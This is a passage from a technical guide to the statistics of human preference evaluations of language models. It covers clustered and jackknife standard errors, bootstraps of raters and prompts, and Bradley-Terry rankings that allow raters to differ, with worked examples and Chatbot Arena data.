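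The spread between raters is uncertain. If raters' win rates follow a normal distribution, an observed SD of 20 points from seven people is compatible with a true SD of 13 to 44 points. Even a perfect confidence interval would apply only to people like these seven, whom the researchers chose from 70 applicants at one university for their English, interest in the research and experience of reviewing stories.

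The published intervals are probably somewhat too narrow as well. The study used profile-likelihood intervals, which keep every value of b₀ that fits the data almost as well as the best one, after refitting the variances for each value. This is better than treating the estimated variances as known, but maximum likelihood tends to underestimate the variance between raters when there are few of them, as Bolker notes in *GLMM FAQ* for random effects with few levels. The cut-off for "almost as well" also comes from large-sample theory, which is less reliable with few raters.

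A simpler case shows the size of the error. With seven normally distributed values, a 95% profile-likelihood interval for the mean contains the true mean about 92% of the time, while an interval that treats the estimated variance as known contains it about 88% of the time. With 30 values, the profile interval reaches 94%.

A t-interval computed from the raters' individual win rates avoids both problems, though it leaves out the variation between pairs. The t-intervals for overall preference are 42% to 78% and 44% to 82%, slightly wider than the mixed-model intervals. For engagement in the high-effort comparison, GPT-5 won 65% of the votes. The mixed-model interval, 50.1% to 80.7%, just excludes 50%, but the t-interval, 48% to 82%, includes it. One of the study's five significant results therefore depends on the method.

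Logistic mixed models have a further source of error, because the software has to approximate the likelihood. It usually uses the Laplace approximation, and *A Transformation Perspective on Marginal and Conditional Models* (2019) notes that researchers have reported problems with it. `glmer` offers more accurate methods only for models with a single random intercept. When the pair variance is zero, the analyst can drop the pair term without changing the fit, then refit the model with `nAGQ = 25` to estimate the rater term more accurately.

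Oberpriller (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, recommends starting with a mixed model however few levels a factor has, and switching to fixed effects only if the fit is singular. That advice comes from ecology and doesn't suit these votes, because fixed effects would limit the claim to the study's own 20 pairs or seven students and would give an infinite estimate for any pair with a unanimous vote.

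## Standard errors and bootstraps that respect shared raters and prompts

An analyst can account for repeated raters and prompts without fitting a mixed model. One way is to calculate the win rate, or the difference between two average ratings, as usual and correct only its standard error. Cluster-robust standard errors do this without assuming that rater effects are normally distributed. Another way is to use a bootstrap, which redraws raters and prompts at random from the study and measures how much the result varies. Both methods work well with many raters but can give misleading results with few.

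### Clustering by rater and by prompt

Suppose four raters each vote on the same five prompts, with 1 for a vote for B and 0 for a vote for A.

| Rater | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Chen | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dina | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Votes for B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

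B wins 12 of 20 votes, or 60%. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, give this formula for the variance:

variance = variance clustered by rater + variance clustered by prompt − variance clustered by their intersection

Clustering by rater compares each rater's votes for B with the three expected at a 60% win rate. The differences are 2, 1, −1 and −2. Their squares add up to 10, and dividing by the square of the number of votes gives a variance of 10/400 = 0.025. For prompts, the expected number is 2.4, so the differences are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, −0.4 and −1.4, and the variance is 3.2/400 = 0.008. An intersection is one rater's votes on one prompt, which here is a single vote. The 12 votes for B each differ from 0.6 by 0.4 and the other eight by 0.6, so the variance is 4.8/400 = 0.012.

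The subtraction prevents double counting. Squaring a rater's total multiplies each of that rater's votes by itself and by all the others. Squaring a prompt's total does the same for the votes on that prompt, so each vote's square is counted twice.

The variance is 0.025 + 0.008 − 0.012 = 0.021, so the standard error is 14.5 percentage points. The coin-toss formula gives 11.0 points, which is the square root of the intersection term (0.012) alone.

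Clustering by rater alone would have given a standard error of 15.8 points, larger than clustering by both rater and prompt. This happens when win rates differ less between prompts than expected by chance, so the prompt term is smaller than the term subtracted. The total can even be negative. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Jackknife Inference with Two-Way Clustering*, recommend calculating standard errors by rater, by prompt and by both, then using the largest, which here is 15.8 points.

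In R, the sandwich package calculates the two-way variance from a regression with only an intercept:

```
fit <- lm(vote_B ~ 1, data = votes)
vcovCL(fit, cluster = ~ rater + item)
```

For ratings, the analyst can apply the same steps to the difference between a rater's two scores on each prompt. Taking the difference cancels the rater's leniency but not their lean. Clustering by rater accounts for lean without requiring the analyst to specify slopes, so the analyst can't leave them out by mistake.

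### From wages to model evaluations

Cameron and colleagues had economic data in mind. One of their examples relates the wages of 5,960 men to the injury rates in their industry and their occupation. Men in the same industry share influences on their pay, as do men in the same occupation, and neither grouping is nested within the other. The standard error for the industry injury rate was 0.40 without clustering, 0.64 clustered by industry and 0.70 clustered by both. Two other groups of researchers arrived at the two-way formula independently.

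Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed that standard errors for automatic tests of language models be clustered by groups of related questions, such as those about one reading passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one. It was 1.9 times as large on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, and only 1.1 times as large on another reading test. The formula works as well with raters as the clusters, but it handles only one kind of cluster at a time.

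Later work has mostly kept to automatic tests. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) packages Miller's advice as a Python library, whose standard data table has columns for the question, the model and the score but none for a rater. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that for one model's score, Miller's formula agrees with a mixed model if all pairs of questions within clusters are equally correlated. If some clusters are much more tightly correlated than others, the two can differ, and Miller's formula is safer because it doesn't assume a common correlation. It also avoids singular fits, like the one in an early simulation by Mandujano Reyes, where a mixed model estimated every variance as zero and so showed no clustering.

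The agreement is less useful for comparing models. Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects, using a mixed model with intercepts for subjects and questions. Its standard error for a difference between two models was 1.30 points, almost the same as the 1.28 from a paired test that ignores subjects. Miller's clustered formula for differences can account for one model being especially good at a subject such as law, but this mixed model can't, because subject intercepts cancel in a comparison, just as rater leniency does.

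Some researchers now cluster standard errors on two factors at once. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) asks language models to answer up to 116 survey questions as each of 2,700 invented people, and clusters by question and by person. With this clustering, the large effects of political ideology remained statistically significant, but several small effects of race and age did not. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) has human respondents rate up to eight short descriptions each and clusters only by respondent, so its standard errors do not account for any correlation between different respondents' ratings of the same description.

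### Why the errors are too small with few raters

Clustered standard errors are reliable only when there are many raters and many prompts. A study with 2,000 prompts and five raters has too few raters.

Each rater is compared with the study's overall win rate, which that rater's own votes helped determine. As a result, the estimated rater variance with R raters is on average only (R − 1)/R of its true value, or two thirds with three raters. Software usually corrects for this by multiplying each of the three terms by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters in that term. In the table of 20 votes, the correction raises the standard error clustered by rater from 15.8 to 18.3 points.

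Even a corrected standard error varies by chance. If the raters agree more than usual, it comes out too small and an ordinary result looks significant. The usual remedy is to replace the cut-off of 1.96 with one from a t-distribution. The degrees of freedom are one less than the number of raters or the number of prompts, whichever is smaller. This gives cut-offs of 4.30 for three raters, 2.45 for seven, 2.26 for ten and 2.05 for 30. For the earlier study with 10 raters and 100 prompts, the interval around 55% widens from 48–62% to 46–64%.

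Cameron and colleagues measured how well these remedies work on simulated data with one observation for every pairing of two kinds of cluster, like one vote per rater on each prompt. They tested two regression coefficients against their true values at the 5% level. The table gives the false-positive rate, averaged over the two coefficients.

| Standard error | 10 by 10 clusters | 20 by 20 | 100 by 100 |
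|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming independence | 23.6% | 33.2% | 61.3% |
| Two-way clustered, cut-off 1.96 | 17.4% | 10.0% | 5.9% |
| Two-way clustered, t cut-off | 13.0% | 8.2% | 5.6% |
| Assuming random effects | 6.4% | 5.5% | 4.5% |

The method in the last row makes the same assumptions as a mixed model with random intercepts, and it does best because the simulated data met them exactly. When Cameron and colleagues made the noise larger for some observations than others, this method's false-positive rate rose to about 13.5% with 10 by 10 clusters and was still about 9% with 100 by 100. Two-way clustered errors with the t cut-off had rates of 12% and 6.5% in the same two cases, so neither method is safe with ten raters if its assumptions fail.

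#### When one rater casts most of the votes

Unequal workloads cause the third problem. A rater who casts half the votes pulls the win rate towards their own, so their votes look closer to the average than they should. Dropping each rater in turn and recalculating the win rate reveals this influence:

jackknife variance = (R − 1)/R × sum of squared changes in the win rate

In the earlier example of a busy rater who cast 550 of the 1,000 votes, B won 55.5%. The corrected standard error clustered by rater is 2.75 points, so B's win rate is two standard errors above 50% and passes the 1.96 cut-off. But dropping the busy rater lowers the win rate by 5.5 points, to 50%, while dropping any other rater changes it by only 0.3 points. The jackknife standard error is 5.3 points, nearly twice the clustered one, which puts B's win rate only about one standard error above 50%.

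MacKinnon and colleagues extend the jackknife to two kinds of cluster by using it for each of the three terms. They tested it on the wages of 28,599 young immigrants to Canada over 12 years in 10 provinces, where the smallest province had 163 people and the largest 6,554. They repeatedly added a made-up policy variable that had no effect on wages. It was significant in 24% of simulations with ordinary two-way standard errors and in 6.5% with the jackknife. Using the largest of the three jackknife errors reduced this to 5.7%. For the real minimum wage, the p-value was 0.014 with the ordinary errors and 0.081 with the jackknife.

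The researchers therefore recommend using the largest of the three jackknife standard errors with a t cut-off, and they provide this method in twowayjack, a package for the statistics program Stata. In a balanced study, the jackknife gives the same rater term as the simple correction, so it is worth the extra work mainly when some raters vote much more than others.

### Averaging down to independent units

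A team can avoid computing clustered standard errors by averaging each rater's votes into one number. In the table of 20 votes, the raters' win rates for B are 100%, 80%, 40% and 20%. A t-test on these four numbers has a standard error of 18.3 points, exactly the same as the corrected standard error clustered by rater. Averaging loses nothing in a balanced study, because a rater's extra votes help only by making that rater's average more precise. With four raters, the t cut-off is 3.18, so the 95% interval extends 58 points either side of 60% and excludes almost no possible win rate.

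If raters cast different numbers of votes, averaging their win rates gives equal weight to each rater rather than to each vote. Teams usually want this, since casting more votes doesn't make a rater's opinion more important.

The choice of unit of analysis can matter more than a correction for multiple tests. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, 13 of the 19 significant differences between systems remained significant after a Holm correction, which tightens the threshold to allow for many tests, but none did when the annotator was the unit of analysis.

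Rater averages don't account for variation due to the choice of prompts, which matters most when there are many raters and few prompts. Averages over independent blocks, like Steen and Markert's, account for variation in both raters and prompts. If each rater is assigned to several blocks, as in Riley and colleagues' study, the block averages are dependent, which rules out a simple test that treats them as independent. A team therefore has to choose between the two layouts before it assigns the work.

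The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using error bars based on the central limit theorem (the source of the 1.96 multiplier) for tests with fewer than a few hundred datapoints. When votes are clustered by rater, the relevant sample size is the number of raters, and hardly any human evaluation has hundreds of them.

### Resampling raters and prompts

To bootstrap a crossed study, an analyst resamples raters and prompts separately, as the multi-bootstrap does with training seeds and test examples. Owen calls this the pigeonhole bootstrap. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains that if a rater is drawn twice and a prompt three times, that rater's vote on that prompt counts six times. The analyst recalculates the win rate for each of a few thousand such draws and uses the standard deviation of those win rates as the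 standard error.

McCullagh proved in 2000 that no resampling method gives exactly the right variance for crossed random effects. According to Owen and Eckles, the pigeonhole bootstrap slightly overestimates the variance. It overstates the chance variation in single votes, but this adds little when raters or prompts vary a lot. For the study with 10 raters and 100 prompts, its standard error would be about 4.2 points instead of 3.8. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the method becomes accurate as the numbers of raters and prompts both grow.

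The bootstrap isn't cautious with three raters. If the analyst redraws only the raters, no draw can produce a win rate for B above the highest of the three raters' own rates or below the lowest. All three raters fall on the same side of the population's median a quarter of the time, so an interval meant to contain that median 95% of the time contains it at most 75% of the time, even with thousands of redraws.

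A bootstrap that resamples only one factor captures the uncertainty from sampling that factor alone, which is why *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* uses separate bootstraps for pairs and annotators. Zeng and colleagues suggest a wild bootstrap for studies with few or unequal clusters. This method randomly flips or rescales each cluster's residuals instead of resampling clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues consider the usual version unsatisfactory for two-way data because it reproduces the correlation within only one kind of cluster.

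#### Three schemes for safety labels

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested what happens when a bootstrap loses track of who gave each label. They used three schemes:

| Scheme | What it draws | Design it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Items and raters | Items, and separately one set of raters for all of them | Every rater judges every item |
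| Raters within items | Items, then a new set of raters for each | Ratings independent between items |
| Batches | Whole batches, then items and one set of raters within each | Each group of raters has its own batch |

Under the middle scheme, a strict rater drawn for one item is no more likely than any other rater to be drawn for the next. Raters' habits therefore average out across items as if each label came from a new person.

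Pandita and colleagues applied the schemes to DICES, in which 123 raters all judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, and to a collection of 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people rated for toxicity in batches of 20. From each dataset they drew three sets of human labels, one to serve as the reference and one for each of two simulated models, A and B. They then changed a fraction of B's labels at random, so a good test should find A better. They repeated this 1,000 times for each total number of ratings.

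One test compared how often each model's most common label for an item matched the reference when 30% of B's labels were changed. On DICES with 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.045 when the scheme kept track of raters and 0.019 when it drew new raters for each item. With 20% changed, the difference in accuracy was not significant under the scheme that tracked raters, even at 50,000 ratings, the largest number tested. Under the other scheme, it took 25,000 ratings to reach significance.

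On the toxicity data, accuracy reached significance with 500 ratings when raters were drawn within items and with 2,500 when whole batches were drawn. Three of the other seven measures also needed five times as many ratings for whole batches, and the other four needed two to two and a half times as many. The fivefold figure is rough because the researchers tried only certain totals. The smaller threshold lies between 250 and 500 and the larger between 1,000 and 2,500, so the true ratio could be from two to ten.

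These results come from simulated changes to labels, not from real models. The simulated models label items and are judged by how well they match people, whereas most alignment studies ask people to judge a model's answers. Because the labels were changed at random, no rater leaned towards A or B. The extra ratings were needed because of raters' general labelling habits, and much of that effect cancels when the same people judge both models. In real comparisons, raters do lean towards one model or the other, and how many extra ratings this requires depends on the raters and the models. The results are good evidence that an analysis should keep track of raters, but they don't justify multiplying a team's own budget by five.

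### Choosing a method

The number of raters narrows the choice most. The limits in the table are rules of thumb, based partly on the simulations above.

| Study | Analysis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 raters | t-test on one average per rater | Detects only very large differences |
| 7 to 30 raters with equal workloads | Mixed model, checked against a t-test on rater averages | Depends on the assumed random effects |
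| 7 to 30 raters with unequal workloads | Two-way jackknife errors with a t cut-off | A dominant rater still leaves little information |
| More than 30 raters and 30 prompts | Two-way clustered errors | Doesn't estimate how much raters or prompts vary |
| At least 10 blocks with no shared raters or prompts | t-test on block averages | Can't separate harsh raters from hard prompts |
| Each rater has their own prompts | Errors clustered by rater | Can't separate raters from prompts |

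Clustering by rater is enough if each rater has their own prompts, because all the votes on a prompt then belong to one rater. Clustering by prompt is enough if each rater votes only once.

The type of outcome matters less. Clustered standard errors and t-tests work for both win rates and average ratings, and the estimates apply to the average rater or vote without the conversion that a logistic mixed model needs. When many ratings are at the top of the scale, an analyst can fit an ordinal mixed model, or compare the share of answers that get the top score and cluster the standard errors. A bootstrap of raters and prompts is most useful for statistics whose standard errors have no simple formula, such as a median or the share of prompts on which B wins the majority, provided there are at least 20 or 30 raters.

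A team that plans another study should fit a mixed model even if it reports clustered errors, because the size of the next study depends on the separate variances for raters and prompts. The team should also name its main analysis before seeing the votes. With few raters, suitable methods can give p-values on opposite sides of the 5% threshold, and a team that tries them all can choose the method that gives the result it prefers.

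## Ranking many models when annotators differ

Five fine-tuned models make ten pairs to compare, and a leaderboard of 100 models makes nearly 5,000. Researchers usually fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model one score, instead of reporting a win rate for every pair. Zermelo introduced the method in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. The standard version has no term for the rater, so it has the same problems as pooling votes between two models, and it also hides raters' disagreement about the order of the models.

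### From votes to scores

In a Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores determines how often one model beats the other:

log-odds that model i beats model j = sᵢ − sⱼ

Suppose annotators cast 100 votes on each pair of models A, B and C. The most likely scores are 0.42 for A, 0.07 for B and −0.49 for C.

| Pair | Observed win rate | Difference in scores | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
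| A against B | 60% | 0.35 | 59% |
| B against C | 65% | 0.56 | 64% |
| A against C | 70% | 0.91 | 71% |

The fit is not exact because the first two score differences determine the third. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 65% of the time, A should beat C 74% of the time. The fitted scores are a compromise that matches each model's total number of wins, such as 130 for A.

Adding the same number to all three scores would not change the predictions, so the analyst has to fix the zero point. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists two common choices: making the scores add up to zero or setting one model's score to zero.

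#### What one score per model assumes

The Bradley-Terry model can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. It also assumes that every rater has the same chance of preferring A to B, and that votes are independent once we know which models they compare.

Assuming that each model has a single score can understate the gap between versions of the same model, which matters when comparing fine-tuned models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare anonymous models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. For different versions of one model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied, so a predicted win rate of 70% becomes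 76%.

Two models fine-tuned from the same base are probably close relatives in this sense. A team that cares about such a pair should therefore report the votes from direct comparisons of the two models as well as their scores.

#### Ties

Davidson's model for ties extends to many competitors. If d is A's score minus B's, the chances that A wins, ties and loses are proportional to e^(d/2), ν and e^(−d/2), where ν sets how common ties are. With d = 0.35 and ν = 0.5, A wins 47% of votes, ties 20% and loses 33%. Among the decisive votes, A still wins 59%.

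Chatbot Arena instead counts a win as two wins and a tie as one win and one loss. This doubles the apparent number of votes, which would make ordinary standard errors too small by a factor of 1.4. The doubling doesn't affect the robust standard errors that Arena uses.

### Chatbot Arena's intervals

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described the site's method in *Chatbot Arena*, when the site had 243,329 votes from 90,051 users. Earlier rankings used Elo scores, which change after every vote and so depend on the order of the votes. The newer method fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, weighting them so that pairs the site shows often don't count more.

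The intervals come from a "sandwich" standard error, which is related to the cluster-robust errors described earlier. It remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong. But it treats each vote as its own cluster, so 50 votes from one user or on one prompt count as much as 50 votes from different users or on different prompts. Chiang and colleagues chose it over a bootstrap because it gave narrower intervals in large simulated samples.

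The company behind the site, LMArena, has since published its ranking code. The code's basic example loads only the names of the two models and the winner, so it has no information about the voter or the prompt.

Repeated voters are less of a problem on Arena than in a study with ten raters, because the average user had cast fewer than three votes. Some users were very active, though. In an early release of 33,000 votes from about 13,000 internet addresses, 42 raters cast at least 50 votes each, and together they cast 13% of the total. By these figures, the average vote came from a rater who cast at least 14 others. The votes covered 20 models, so few of a user's votes compared the same pair. The intervals are probably only slightly too narrow, unless users have tastes that affect many pairs at once, such as a preference for long answers.

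Even a small correction to the intervals could change the reported ranks. In sample output for LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1,124 points (95% interval 1,118 to 1,131), followed by an earlier preview of it with 1,098 (1,082 to 1,114). LMArena, now called Arena, also publishes a rank spread for each model, which is the range of ranks consistent with its interval and those of the other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro is alone in first place because the two intervals don't overlap. They would overlap if both were 17% wider, which corresponds to a design effect of about 1.4. A direct test of the difference between the two scores would stay significant up to a design effect of about 2.3.

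### Three ways to let raters differ

#### A sensitivity for each rater

The simplest extension multiplies the difference in scores by a number for each rater:

log-odds that rater k votes for i over j = θₖ × (sᵢ − sⱼ)

A rater with a high θ notices small differences in quality, and a rater with θ = 0 votes at random. If θ is negative, the rater tends to choose the model with the lower score. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed this version in *am-ELO* and call θ the annotator's ability.

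Two papers apply the same idea to language models that act as judges. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) allows only positive sensitivities. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the difference in scores by a separate number for each judge, so a small number means a sensitive judge.

This model needs a second constraint, because doubling all the scores and halving all the sensitivities leaves the predictions unchanged. Liu and colleagues make the sensitivities add up to 1, while Xu and colleagues make the logarithms of the sensitivities add up to 0. If sensitivities can be negative, the analyst also has to decide which end of the ranking is the top, because reversing the sign of every score and sensitivity leaves the predictions unchanged too. When Liu and colleagues ran their program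 five times without their constraint, two runs appeared to give one order and three the reverse. Their constraint fixes the direction, on the assumption that most raters vote responsibly.

Sensitivities are also hard to estimate when the models are close in quality. If all the scores are equal, θ has no effect on the votes. If there are only two models, θ multiplies a single score difference, so its effect can't be separated from the rater's lean towards one of them.

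Liu and colleagues tested their method on the early Arena release, using the 4,321 votes from the 42 raters who had each cast at least 50. They measured how well each method predicted votes by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen win a higher predicted chance of winning than a randomly chosen loss. Ordinary Elo scored 0.749, a Bradley-Terry fit 0.750 and the version with sensitivities 0.758. The gain is about as large as the reported uncertainty of ±0.007 on each figure, so it is weak evidence that sensitivities improve prediction.

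The method did better with simulated bad annotators. Liu and colleagues altered the votes of up to half the annotators in four ways: reversing them, changing them all to ties, randomly changing each win to a tie or a loss, or mixing these three. Changing all votes to ties barely affected any method's ranking. For the other three alterations, using sensitivities cut the inconsistency in the ranking to 30% of its level under Elo. Nearly all the altered annotators got negative sensitivities, and a cut-off at zero identified them with an F1 score of about 90%.

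The third kind of alteration is less random than it sounds because it never leaves a win as a win. These raters therefore contradict their original votes more often than a coin toss would, so the simulation provides little evidence about raters who guess. None of the four kinds represents a careful rater with unusual tastes.

Xu and colleagues found that ordinary Bradley-Terry intervals missed the true scores more often as the number of votes grew, while intervals from their own model stayed close to 95% coverage. They simulated the data from their own model, in which all judges agree on the order and differ only in sensitivity. If the judges share the work evenly, pooling their votes would still give the right order with enough votes, but the estimated differences between scores would be the wrong size.

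#### A reliability for each rater

Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013, assumes that some votes are mistakes. Each rater has a reliability η between 0 and 1, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes as the probability of agreeing with the true preference between two items. If p is the Bradley-Terry probability that i beats j, then:

probability that rater k votes for i = ηₖ × p + (1 − ηₖ) × (1 − p)

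A rater with η = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, one with η = 0.5 guesses, and one with η = 0 reverses every vote. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, instead assume that a rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability q and otherwise tosses a coin. The two assumptions give the same vote probabilities when q = 2η − 1, so reversing 10% of votes is equivalent to guessing on 20%.

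The table shows how often three raters choose the better of two models. Low sensitivity and low reliability are hard to tell apart when the models are close, but not when one is much better.

| Rater | Difference of 0.9 | Difference of 3 | Difference of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 71% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Sensitivity of 0.5 | 61% | 82% | 95% |
| Reliability of 0.8 | 63% | 77% | 80% |

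The less sensitive rater has trouble only with close comparisons, while the less reliable one also makes mistakes on easy ones, as people do when they click through a task without reading. Xu and colleagues argue that Crowd-BT suits workers who answer randomly or maliciously, and that judge models rarely do either.

Crowd-BT also needs a fixed zero point and a fixed direction, since replacing every η with 1 − η and reversing the scores gives the same predictions. The formula of Aczel and colleagues doesn't have the direction problem because q can't be negative. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) explains that when votes are sparse, Chen and colleagues add an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, judged by a perfectly reliable rater. This prevents a model that has won all its votes from getting an infinite score.

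#### A shift in the scores for each rater

The third approach gives each rater their own scores for the models:

log-odds that rater k votes for i over j = (sᵢ + uᵢₖ) − (sⱼ + uⱼₖ)

The shift uᵢₖ is how much more rater k likes model i than the average rater does. The shifts come from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the analyst estimates their standard deviation. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) gives a Bayesian version and credits the idea to Böckenholt (2001). With two models, the difference between a rater's two shifts is the rater intercept from the logistic regression for head-to-head votes.

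The shifts also account for the correlation between a rater's votes on different pairs that share a model, as *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) notes. If Ana dislikes model A's style, she will tend to vote against A whether the other answer comes from B or C.

Making the scores add up to zero fixes the zero point for the average rater. Adding the same number to all of one rater's shifts still has no effect, so only the differences between that rater's shifts are meaningful.

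For a few models, an analyst can fit this in lme4 by creating a column for each model except one. The column for A is 1 when A's answer comes first, −1 when it comes second and 0 when A isn't in the pair. With three models and C as the reference, the formula is:

```
glmer(first_wins ~ 0 + A + B + (0 + A + B | rater), family = binomial)
```

The number of variances and correlations grows quickly with the number of models. The bpcs version avoids this by using a single SD for all the shifts.

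Shared tastes could also explain part of the Arena result for related models. If a user dislikes the style of all Llama models, that dislike cancels out when two of them are compared but adds noise when one is compared with an unrelated model. Bakshi and colleagues mention this explanation but can't test it with the Arena data. The explanation would require large differences between users. An SD of 0.7 in log-odds, as in the first GPT-5 comparison of short stories, would make votes between related models only about 1.08 times as decisive. An SD of about 1.6 would be needed to explain the whole factor of 1.37.

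### Two camps with different tastes

Suppose ten careful raters each vote 100 times on every pair of models A, B and C. Six of them like concise answers and in effect give the models scores of 1, 0 and −1. The other four like detailed answers and in effect give them −1, 0 and 1. Each rater chooses their favourite model over their least favourite 88% of the time, so the two groups are equally consistent.

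The table shows each method's estimate of how often A beats C, assuming that prompts don't differ.

| Method | Treatment of the four raters | A's win rate against C | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | Same as the other six | 58% | 56% to 61% |
| Sensitivity | Negative ability | 88% for the other six | 87% to 89% |
| Crowd-BT | Reliability of 0 | 88% for a reliable rater | 87% to 89% |
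| Shifts in scores | Different tastes | 60% for a typical rater | 25% to 87% |

The sensitivity model fits these data perfectly. Under the constraint that Liu and colleagues use, the six raters get an ability of 0.5, the four get −0.5, and the models' scores are 2, 0 and −2. Liu and colleagues recommend warning or excluding raters with negative ability, and suggest that platforms could reward raters in proportion to their ability. If the team excluded the four, it would lose careful raters, and the remaining votes would look nearly unanimous. Versions of the model that forbid negative values would treat the four as if they were guessing.

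When model scores can shift from rater to rater, the six raters have log-odds of 2 in favour of A over C, and the other four have −2. The average is 0.4, with a standard error of 0.65, so the data don't show which model most people would prefer. The interval in the table is a t-interval calculated from these ten values, and a mixed model would give a similar interval.

The wide interval is right if the claim covers other raters. Even if 60% of the population prefers concise answers, about one in six samples of ten new raters would include at least six who don't. With such a sample, the sensitivity model and Crowd-BT would rank C first, with intervals just as narrow as before.

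Sensitivity and reliability are still useful, because some raters are careless, and a model that gives them less weight will rank the others' preferences more precisely. Agreement with the majority can't distinguish a careless rater from one with unusual tastes, but consistency with the rater's own earlier votes can. A rater from either camp who compared A and C twice would make the same choice 79% of the time, while one who guessed would do so half the time. Qian and colleagues found that their judge models' sensitivity correlated strongly with a similar check, which counts how often a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

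#### When raters disagree about only some models

Annotators' tastes are seldom exact opposites. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three answers to a coding question. Answer A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. An expert prefers A to B 62% of the time, while two general-purpose judges prefer it only 15% of the time. All three judges rank C last.

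Pooling the votes puts B first, with A winning only 31% of its comparisons with B, and more votes from the same judges make this result look more certain. Giving each judge a sensitivity can't represent the disagreement either, because a negative value for the expert would put A above B but would also put C above both.

Yu and colleagues therefore combine a sensitivity with a set of shifts:

log-odds that judge k votes for i over j = γₖ × (mᵢ − mⱼ) + (vᵢₖ − vⱼₖ)

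Here m is the consensus score, γ is the judge's sensitivity to the consensus and v is the judge's remaining preference for particular models. Three constraints separate these terms: the sensitivities average 1, the remaining preferences average zero across judges, and those preferences are uncorrelated with the consensus scores. The method also assumes that a few underlying dimensions, such as expertise, explain the preferences.

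This shows a team which judges disagree and about which models. But the intervals assume a fixed panel of judges and reflect only the uncertainty from the limited number of votes. Their width would shrink towards zero as the same three judges kept voting. Generalizing to other raters requires treating the shifts as draws from a population of raters, with enough raters to estimate how much the shifts vary.

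### Shifts for groups of people

When each person votes only once or twice, no method can estimate individual tastes well, but an analyst can still estimate the average taste of a group. Petrova and colleagues did this with their 23,404 participants and 28 models, in a framework they call HUMAINE. Their formula for the advantage of model i over model j is:

advantage = (sᵢ − sⱼ) + [(ageᵢ + ethnicityᵢ + politicsᵢ) − (ageⱼ + ethnicityⱼ + politicsⱼ)]/√3

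Each term in the square brackets is a shift in one model's score for the participant's group. Dividing by √3 keeps the three shifts combined on the same scale as a single shift. The advantage then goes into Davidson's model for ties without being halved, so a score difference of 0.2 here corresponds to 0.4 in the usual Bradley-Terry model.

Petrova and colleagues constrain the scores to sum to zero and each model's shifts to average zero across age groups, across ethnic groups and across political groups. Without the second constraint, a model's score could go up and its shift in every age group go down by the same amount without changing any prediction. They estimate how large the shifts are for each characteristic, starting from the assumption that they are small, with an average SD of 0.08.

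Models' ranks changed about twice as much across age groups as across ethnic or political groups. Some of this movement is due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly the same score and could easily swap places. But chance affects all three comparisons, so the larger shifts for age are still good evidence that age groups differ more. Although Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall, young Americans ranked Magistral Medium first.

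The formula has no term for the individual participant, although people could take part once for each group they belonged to and return for later rounds. Petrova and colleagues say their model handles membership in several groups, and it does separate the effects of age, ethnicity and politics. But it treats two votes by one person as no more alike than votes by two people from the same groups. This has little effect on the intervals here because there was only about one comparison per person, but it would matter if the same design used a small panel of regular participants.

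Leaving out individual tastes also means that the group shifts show only how the averages differ. Two young Americans with the same ethnicity and politics may disagree about a model more than the average young and old participants do. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a dataset of decisions in mental healthcare, instead includes parameters for each annotator to preserve differences between clinicians.

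### When a handful of votes decides the ranking

A ranking can also depend on a few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. They estimated how much each vote affected the difference between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the Bradley-Terry model to check whether the order changed.

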